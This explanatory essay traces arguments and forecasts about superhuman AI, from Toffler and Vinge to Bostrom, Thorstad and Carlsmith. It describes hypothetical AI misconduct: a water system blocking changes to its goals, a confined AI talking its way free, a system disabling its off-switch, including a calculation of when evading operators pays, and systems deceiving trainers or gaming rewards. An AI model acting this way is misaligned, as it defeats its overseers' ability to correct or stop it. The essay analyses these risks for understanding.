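# Are humans on a collision course with machines smarter than themselves? The arguments, the forecasts and the evidence

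## Where the idea of a collision with the future comes from

Writers on the future have long described rapid technological change as something people will collide with. Some have applied this image to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that machines will one day exceed human intelligence and that humanity is on a collision course with that day. It is hard to say whether the arrival of such machines would lead to a collision, because the image combines two separate claims. The first, a mismatch of pace, is that technology will change faster than people, laws and institutions can adapt. The second, a conflict of interests, is that machines more capable than humans will pursue goals that harm or displace humans.

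As an example of a mismatch of pace, suppose a health ministry needs four years to test and license a diagnostic program, while developers replace such programs every six months. When the licence arrives, hospitals are using a version eight releases newer, which nobody has checked. This can happen even if the program does exactly what its makers intend. As an example of a conflict of interests, suppose engineers put a system that plans better than any of them in charge of a region's water supply, with instructions to keep the reservoirs full. It does this by cutting off the farms, and it blocks every attempt to change its instructions because new ones would mean emptier reservoirs. The farms would be cut off even if the engineers had spent fifty years building the system.

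Either claim can be true without the other. Obedient machines could put people out of work faster than they can retrain, and machines with harmful goals could take over so gradually that each generation would find the changes normal. The claims also need different evidence. Figures on how fast firms adopt AI help measure the pace of change, but they are little help in predicting what a machine more capable than its makers would do.

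### Toffler and future shock

The phrase "collision with the future" goes back to Alvin Toffler, an American journalist who became a futurist. In a 1965 article for the magazine *Horizon*, he introduced the term "future shock", modelled on the culture shock that travellers suffer. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he asked readers to imagine an entire society, including its weakest and most traditional members, suddenly set down in a new world. In his best-selling book *Future Shock* (1970), which grew out of the article, he predicted that millions of mentally healthy people in the richest and most technically advanced countries would suffer an "abrupt collision with the future" before the end of the century.

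Toffler began his explanation with travellers. Abroad, a "yes" may mean no, a fixed price may be negotiable and laughter may express anger, so travellers' everyday cues stop working. He argued that people who never leave home can lose their cues in the same way if the culture around them changes quickly enough. In his account, too much change in too short a time causes stress, disorientation and a growing inability to make rational decisions.

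Toffler separated the speed of change from its direction, and thought that speed had its own consequences, which were sometimes more important than those of direction. The sociologist William Ogburn had earlier traced social stress to "cultural lag", in which some parts of society change faster than others. Toffler added a lag between the pace of change in the surroundings as a whole and the limited pace at which humans respond. He illustrated it with a motorway exit, where the sign has to stand further back the faster the cars are going. If reading and reacting take five seconds, a driver needs about 45 metres of warning at twenty miles an hour and about 135 at sixty, wherever the exit leads.

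None of this made Toffler an enemy of technology. As Kirkus Reviews (1970) noted when the book came out, he thought the coming changes inevitable but not necessarily for the worse. He wrote that the world needed more technology, and that turning back the clock would condemn billions of people to misery. What he wanted was selection, and he proposed that society put four questions to any major innovation before its release:

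- What will it do to the natural environment, including far away and years later?
- What will it do to social, cultural and psychological life? He credited transistor radios, for instance, with a part in the resurgence of Arab nationalism.
- How will it alter people's values?
- Will it speed up further change, or help to control it?

Toffler wanted society to be ready to block a technology that seemed likely to do serious damage. He wanted to control the spread of technologies into use but leave research free. Companies would employ staff to study the consequences of their products and might have to publish the results of a local trial before a general release. A technology ombudsman would investigate complaints and could sue for damages. Toffler preferred self-policing where it worked, but expected it to fail often.

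He also wanted the public to take part, in what he called "anticipatory democracy". Slaughter's *From future shock to social foresight*, a critical history of the idea, describes a proposal for a continuing plebiscite on the future, "social futures assemblies" across the United States, and simulations in which citizens could try out alternatives. Hawaii attempted something similar. Organisers polled citizens on the futures they expected and wanted, had the answers acted out on television as scenarios, and held a vote.

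One of the technologies Toffler wanted to screen resembles a present-day AI assistant. Computer scientists of the time imagined a program called OLIVER that would work out its owner's values from his words and choices, keep track of how they changed, and make larger and larger decisions for him. Toffler, who treated the collision throughout as a mismatch of pace, discussed OLIVER as possible relief for people with too much to decide. He asked who should have one and on what terms, but not whether it might come to serve ends other than its owner's.

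Critics objected even to that. *Future Shock* (1974), a short reply to the book of the same name, distinguishes the pace of technology from that of change in how people live. It is probably by the computer scientist John McCarthy, since its file name carries the initials JMC. Nuclear power was a great technical advance, but someone who presses a light switch cannot tell whether the current came from uranium or coal. If that is right, a count of inventions is poor evidence of shock. The futurist Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), found the case for acceleration close to circular, because Toffler conceded that change has no absolute measure and then relied on scholars' widespread agreement that many social processes were speeding up. Curry also observed that readers remember the shock but almost nothing of the remedies.

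Slaughter argued that Toffler treated change as a wholly external force and said too little about the companies, agencies and other powers that choose which technologies to develop and sell. The criticism also applies to the collision metaphor, which assumes two bodies on set paths. If people are making the thing they are about to hit, some of them can steer it, so a forecast of a collision has to include a forecast of what they will do.

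### From acceleration to the singularity

Thomas Frey, an American futurist and public speaker, applied Toffler's image to superhuman machines in an April 2014 essay, *The Singularity and Our Collision Path with the Future* (Frey, 2014). The essay is cheerful and does not argue that humans and machines will collide. The word "collision" appears only in the title. Frey wrote that the stock-market crash of 1929 threw people backwards, but that the singularity promises to catapult them forward into a kind of enlightenment. He imagined a music player that reads the listener's heartbeat and brainwaves and plays only the right songs. He also imagined a superhuman intelligence made by linking many flawed human brains, much as Google builds a reliable system from thousands of unreliable computers. Near the end he asked whether a machine has any stake in the welfare of other machines, and answered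 that it was far too early to know.

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technological change, driven by superhuman intelligence, becomes unpredictable. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. For example, 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Frey credited the modern use to a "1958 interview" with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped to design early computers. Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, so he could not have given an interview in 1958. The words come from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which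 human affairs could not continue in their known form.

Ulam's sentence is weak support for a prophecy, because he was summarising a conversation from memory and does not make clear who chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence is about technology and "changes in the mode of human life" and does not mention intelligent machines, so it is closer to Toffler's subject than to Frey's.

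Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought machines into the idea of a singularity. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, he had used the word in *Omni* magazine before he wrote the essay that made it famous; his own list of sources dates the *Omni* piece to January 1983. He wrote the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He described four ways to reach it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such intelligence drives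 research, he argued, it can produce still greater intelligence in less time. The statistician I. J. Good had called this feedback an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge thought existing models of the world would be useless beyond that point.

He inferred from the steady improvement of computer hardware that the means would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

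Vinge added a conflict of interests. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think people could prevent such a machine, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that people could confine it. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards has a year to reflect for every half-minute of theirs, and will sooner or later think of "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Vinge did not think built-in rules would work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

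The argument from the prisoner explains how a machine that wanted to get out might manage it, but assumes that it would want to. Vinge was less certain of disaster than his abstract, which announces the end of the human era, might suggest. He called extinction one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He also allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the early 1990s could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress would level off before closing the gap. He hoped that people might enhance their own minds and become their own successors. Even the best outcome, in which minds could merge, copy themselves and live indefinitely, seemed to him too strange to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil.

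### Joy, Kurzweil and Leonhard on the same prospect

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave general readers the darkest account of this prospect. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say in a hotel bar that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics above all because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, goes off only once. He also feared that small groups would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants, to do enormous damage. Much of the essay is therefore about accidents and malicious people, and it does not fit neatly as a warning about either a mismatch of pace or a conflict with machines.

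Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined the continent to North America, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, though governments might tax those industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is a good answer to Toffler's worry that change would come too fast for people to adapt, but it doesn't answer Moravec, because the marsupials were displaced even though they had thousands of years to adapt.

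Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that the developments were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, treats the merger with machines that had disturbed Joy as the next stage of human development. If people and machines become one, the supposed conflict no longer has two sides. This resolves it only for the people who merge, and only if the resulting beings still care about what those people cared about.

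The Swiss-based futurist Gerd Leonhard accepted much of the forecast but objected to what people would give up. In *Preparing for the Singularity*, an excerpt from his book *Technology vs. Humanity: The Coming Clash Between Man and Machine*, Leonhard (2016) agreed that computers would soon have the capacity of a human brain. Kurzweil had told an audience in 2015 that people would expand the brain's neocortex and become "more godlike". Leonhard called trading humanness for unlimited nonbiological intelligence a downgrade. In this excerpt at least, the "clash" in his subtitle is about a choice humans would make about themselves, so he could accept all of Kurzweil's dates and still not welcome the change.

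### Terms, and what a probability of harm means

People arguing about the singularity often confuse different events. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A computer could have the processing power of a brain without being either. Leonhard reports that Kurzweil expected such a computer by 2025. Vinge thought the software would probably be tricky and arrive well after the hardware.

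*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. The water system described above is misaligned. Alignment alone would not protect everybody, since the makers may intend harm. For example, a passage that troubled Joy, which turned out to be by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, describes one possible future in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and finds the rest of humanity superfluous.

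An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and comparably serious loss of humanity's prospects or control. The mass disorientation Toffler feared would do grave harm but fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

Forecasters put probabilities on such events, although none of them can happen repeatedly under the same conditions. A forecaster who gives existential catastrophe a 10 per cent chance this century is expressing a degree of belief, roughly that it is as likely as rolling a seven on a ten-sided die. The die can be rolled many times to check the odds, but a single outcome cannot show whether the forecaster's number was right. Ulam recalled that von Neumann foresaw much of the politics leading to the Second World War, and then considered another calamity almost immediately after it "extremely likely", which did not happen. If "extremely likely" meant 90 per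 cent, the forecast could have been perfectly judged and still had a one in ten chance of failing.

Observers can check a forecaster's record over many questions. About a tenth of the events given a 10 per cent chance should happen. A common scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.3, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The rule fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. Trust in such a forecast has to rest on the argument behind it and on the forecaster's record with smaller and nearer events.

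A number also means little until the forecaster names the size of the harm, the date and the conditions. "AI will harm humanity" could mean anything from a decade of lost clerical jobs to human extinction. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent over ten years and 53 per cent over seventy-five, so two people with the same view of the danger can quote very different figures. If a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by then if it does arrive, the overall risk from superintelligence is 5 per cent, but a headline may report either the 10 per cent or the 5 per cent.

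The early predictions meet this standard only in part. Toffler gave a number (millions of people) and a date (by the end of the century), said the worst would happen unless people acted, and asked readers to take every "will" as "probably". He gave no measure that would separate future shock from ordinary unhappiness. Vinge gave a clear window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is still open in October 2026, but no probability for any of the outcomes he thought might follow. Curry would also ask for a stated theory of how the change comes about, so that events can count against the forecast before its date passes.

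## Arguments that smarter machines would come into conflict with humans

Vinge assumed that a confined machine would want to get out, and other writers have tried to explain why. They argue that machines able to do AI research will improve themselves until they far surpass people. They also argue that intelligence will not give these machines good goals, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and that developers do not know how to give a machine the goals they intend. Some well-known critics reject one of these claims and accept the rest.

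### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines would rapidly improve themselves goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good welcomed this prospect, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

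Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The machine's makers are in the same position, since they are also building something more capable than themselves that may not share their aims. Good also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict with each other.

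Good's reasoning shows that improvement could feed on itself, but not how strongly. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machines, measured in some unit, and suppose that it grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*ᵖ

where *t* is time in years, *c* sets the initial speed, and *p* sets how much each gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1, intelligence begins by growing at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of *p*. The paths then separate:

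| *p* | *I* after *t* years | *I* after nine years | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 2.1 | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
| 1 | *e* to the power 0.1*t* | 2.5 | 6.9 years each |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | 10 | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

With *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *I* becomes infinite at year ten. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation would have to fail before then, but machines might already have become far more intelligent. The outcome depends heavily on *p*, which is hard to observe. After nine years, intelligence reaches 2.6 with *p* = 1.1 and 2.5 with *p* = 1, so a decade of measurements could easily fail to distinguish the two. After fifty years, it reaches about 1,000 with *p* = 1.1 and about 150 with *p* = 1, and with *p* = 1.1 it becomes infinite at year one hundred.

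The philosopher David Chalmers defended a *p* of at least 1 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in intelligence over an average person enabled him to design a computer, when the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and is no evidence about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems, so intelligence and design ability are different.

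Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks people underrate how much growth an explosion requires. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Even with doubling every two years, which is very fast for anything, it takes 20 years. Explosions therefore usually need *p* above 1, as in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. World population once seemed to be on such a path, and a model published in 1960 had it becoming infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

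Thorstad's main reason to expect a low *p* is that good ideas become harder to find. American drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they needed far more labour and capital to keep up that pace. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

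This is good evidence that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known statement of the whole argument, treats the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. If effort grows as *I*ᵃ and difficulty as *I*ᵇ, the rate grows as *I*ᵖ, where *p* = *a* − *b*. The history of drugs and chips suggests that *b* is well above zero. It provides little evidence about *a*, because chips never did the research on chips. Companies had to train and pay each additional engineer, but a machine that can do research can be copied, so research effort would grow as the machines improved.

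Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better AI needs minerals, chip factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these could speed up a thousandfold overnight. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips can take only so much energy before they overheat. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which would be enough for a mismatch of pace, but progress would not keep accelerating into an explosion.

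He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. That result depends on the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad uses the same problem of scale against the other side. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Without an agreed unit for *I*, neither side can say what *p* is. Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research bear directly on the question, but they cover only a short stretch of the curve.

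The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. In late 2008 he debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, in a long series of blog posts later collected as a book. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he disputes, in which a single AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and race ahead. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson's reply that intelligence is just a name for doing many mental tasks well by using many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

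On this view, the thousands of improvements needed would come from thousands of firms that sell them to one another. If better software makes it easier to write software, it does so for every firm that buys it. A project that kept its advances to itself would lose the income from selling them and have to out-invent everyone else.

Despite these doubts, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that its rulers are highly unlikely to be much like us, according to Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Slow growth would give people longer to notice and correct mistakes, but it could still end in a conflict of interests. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes a case for danger that does not rely on an explosion.

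### Why the goals might clash

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as Brundage summarises it, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. There is no contradiction in someone as clever as Einstein wanting only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess, which gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent. The thesis contradicts many people's expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and do it. Such a machine may learn exactly what people mean by "good" without wanting to be good.

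The thesis is about what is possible in principle, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals could still go together in practice. Developers train AI systems on human writing and select the ones people like, rather than picking minds at random from everything possible. That may well make decent goals more likely, but this claim is about a particular training method and needs its own evidence. Intelligence alone is little reassurance, since intelligent humans have committed atrocities.

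Stephen Omohundro, in the 2008 conference paper *The Basic AI Drives*, and later Bostrom argued that machines with odd goals would get in people's way. They reasoned that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

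A simple calculation shows why a system might resist being shut down. Suppose its task takes ten days, and each day there is a 5 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off. Its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If it could disable the switch without anybody noticing, it would be certain to finish. The advantage is the same whether the task is to design a vaccine or to count blades of grass, and it doesn't depend on the system fearing death or wanting to dominate.

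If the operators catch half of all attempts to disable the switch, and shut the system down each time, the system does better to leave the switch alone, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of finishing its task rather than 50. If its skill improves until the operators catch only one attempt in five, it does better to try, although its goal has not changed. A system with an incentive to seek power will therefore not necessarily do so, because the choice also depends on its chance of being caught. For the same reason, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

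Carlsmith thinks this makes misaligned AI unlike other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A capable system with a reason to keep its power would work against the people trying to contain it.

These arguments apply only to systems that pursue goals by making plans. Carlsmith lists three conditions. The system must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model must represent reasonably accurately what the system would gain by having power over people. Even a highly accurate program for reading X-rays meets none of these conditions.

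Society might therefore get most of what it wants from AI without building anything that meets those conditions. A hospital could use one program to read scans, another to schedule operations and another to order supplies, and people could combine the results. None of the programs would plan for the hospital as a whole or for anything beyond it. This idea of many bounded services is associated with Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is among the works Carlsmith set out to answer.

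Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously, and warns against relying on the intuition that a task obviously needs an agent. But he expects planning and awareness of the wider world to be necessary or very useful for much of what people want done. These abilities might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated, even if nobody wants them. Bounded services would be safer as long as people kept choosing them, but the hospital staff who combine the results are slow and expensive, and a manager will be tempted to buy a system that does their part as well.

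### Whether training gives machines the intended goals

If developers could reliably give a machine the goals they wanted, orthogonality would be harmless, since high intelligence can go with good goals as well as bad ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, that developers can't do this. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers now "cultivate" AI models rather than fashion them. Programmers used to write each rule by hand and could read it afterwards. A language model instead learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and abilities such as reasoning emerge in ways nobody fully understands.

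One way training can go wrong is that developers reward the wrong thing. If a company rewards a customer-service system for high ratings, the system may learn to flatter customers instead of solving their problems. In a more extreme example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a machine told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such cases specification gaming, because the system satisfies its instructions while defeating their purpose.

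Several goals can also earn the same reward. Suppose that in every training example the honest answer is also the one that pleases the supervisor. A system that values honesty and a system that values approval will then score equally well, so the developers cannot tell from the score which one they have made. They will find out only when an honest answer would displease the supervisor, perhaps after the system is in use.

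More testing helps unless the system can recognise when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into a set of related claims. It lists as a precondition the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in training because of what that would allow it to do later.

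El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that Yudkowsky and Soares conclude too much from this. They argue that the opacity of these models mainly reflects the complexity of neural networks and does not prove that a model has a strategy of its own. They are right that not knowing a system's goals is different from knowing that they are bad. A defender of the book can reply that most possible goals leave no particular place for humans, so ignorance should itself be worrying. That reply works if training picks goals more or less at random from a very wide range, but not if training on human language and human approval narrows the range a good deal. This part of the dispute depends mainly on whether training reliably narrows the range for systems much more capable than their trainers.

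Carlsmith's view falls in between. He expects it to be very hard to build a powerful system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that doesn't do so in the circumstances it actually meets, and he is much less sure how hard that is. They can limit a system's abilities and access, monitor it, and train strongly against any grab for power they can see. To deceive them, a system has to care about the future, stand to gain something from being released, and avoid getting caught. Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific pattern of behaviour and doesn't know how common to expect it to be. But he notes that firms may release a system they have doubts about because it is very profitable or because a competitor is about to release one. The book's title, by contrast, implies that failure is close to certain.

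### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in the argument, assuming that the earlier premises are true. All the estimates concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
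| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

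Carlsmith put the product at about 5 per cent. He thought it far from inevitable that a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would grow into a total and permanent loss of control. He also expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the less responsible developers to put pressure on the rest.

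In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He may not have come to think machines were harder to control. If it is certain that such systems will be built and that people will want them, the first two numbers become 100 per cent, and multiplying the other four gives 9.9 per cent. News about AI's growing capabilities can therefore nearly double the estimate without any news about alignment.

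Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises like this can give too low an estimate. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the world is a safe one, where each of three bad steps has a 10 per cent chance, or a dangerous one, where each has a 90 per cent chance. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The correct figure is 36.5 per cent, because the first bad step is strong evidence that the world is the dangerous one, which makes the other steps more likely. Adding premises also tends to lower the estimate if people are reluctant to go above 90 per cent, since ten premises at 90 per cent multiply to only 35 per cent. And a catastrophe could happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises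 being true, for instance if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity.

The estimate can also come out too high. Carlsmith had a general sense that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also acknowledged that most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues already worried about it. Using fewer premises doesn't solve this, because a single premise can contain several unstated conditions. When he tried a version with three premises, he again got about 5 per cent (65% × 35% × 20%), but he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

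With low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The single figure is therefore much less useful than the list of premises, which two people who disagree can use to find out where they differ.

### Superior ability and conflict

The claim that machines will exceed human intelligence is only part of the first premise in Carlsmith's chain. Chess programs have played better than any human for years without any conflict of interests. A conflict requires a machine with goals that clash with people's, the means to pursue those goals, and people who fail to correct it in time. The misaligned water system described earlier could cut off the farms because it controlled the valves. If a person had to turn each valve by hand, the system would only have been a bad planning program.

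Writers who think superior intelligence is enough to give machines power over humans often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith shares much of their worry but finds the comparison far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human power depends on culture and technology built up over generations, and in many environments a single human with no education or equipment would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build and empower AI.

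This distinction weakens the inference from intelligence to power, but only for a machine on its own. AI systems can also form groups, use existing technology and invent more, and their owners may give them money, authority and access to computer networks because it is useful to do so. People partly decide how much access AI systems get, and the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out that decision.

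AI could also do serious harm without surpassing humans. Grey and Segerie separate misalignment from misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI that works as designed, and from systemic risks, such as a gradual loss of human control that is not the goal of any single machine. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate excludes both misuse and systemic risks. He also allows that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, as long as people choose it deliberately and knowingly.

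### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to identify where experts disagree about AI risk. They analysed what guests had said on the subject in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview programme, between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into five kinds of premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. They then used the models to pair optimistic with pessimistic arguments and find the premises on which each pair disagreed. They called a disagreement a root disagreement if settling the others would not remove it.

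On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other outright. Of the root disagreements, 40.1 per cent were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about current facts and 11.1 per cent about values. Current facts made up a larger share of all the premises, at 38.6 per cent. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be bad, but they disagree about how things work and what will happen.

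One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control impossible. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from the failures of others. Across the debate, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, so the two sides were often arguing about different steps. Other optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it did not evolve. That does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, since the system with the ten-day task had no drives beyond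 finishing it.

The percentages describe only guests chosen by one podcast's host, and they depend on how language models identified and classified premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but not about the later sorting of disagreements. The broad pattern is more believable than the exact percentages, because a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed more over causes and forecasts than over morals. Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow disagreements about causes, and that forecasts can change as evidence comes in. Waiting for evidence should work for LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute over how gradually capability arrives, but it would be a reckless way to settle their dispute over whether people could recover from losing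 control.

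## Arguments over whether speed itself is the danger

Some writers think rapid change could badly damage a society even if its machines always obeyed. Others reply that society changes much more slowly than the technology in its laboratories, or that slow progress is more dangerous because it leaves people exposed to existing threats for longer.

### Laws that arrive late

Toffler built on the idea of cultural lag, which William Ogburn set out in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished a society's material culture, such as its machines and buildings, from its "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and institutions that people use to manage them. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories began to fill with fast, heavy machinery around 1870, but courts kept applying rules from an age of small workshops, under which an injured worker usually got nothing unless he could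 prove that his employer was at fault. States did not begin to replace those rules with compensation laws until around 1910.

Forty years of uncompensated injuries did great harm, but the country survived, and reformers gained more evidence from every accident. Cultural lag alone is therefore a reason to expect hardship. To argue for catastrophe, a writer also has to show that some harm could be so large, or so hard to undo, that nobody would have a second chance.

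David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people may miss even their first chance. The dilemma he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what it will do, but by the time its effects are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

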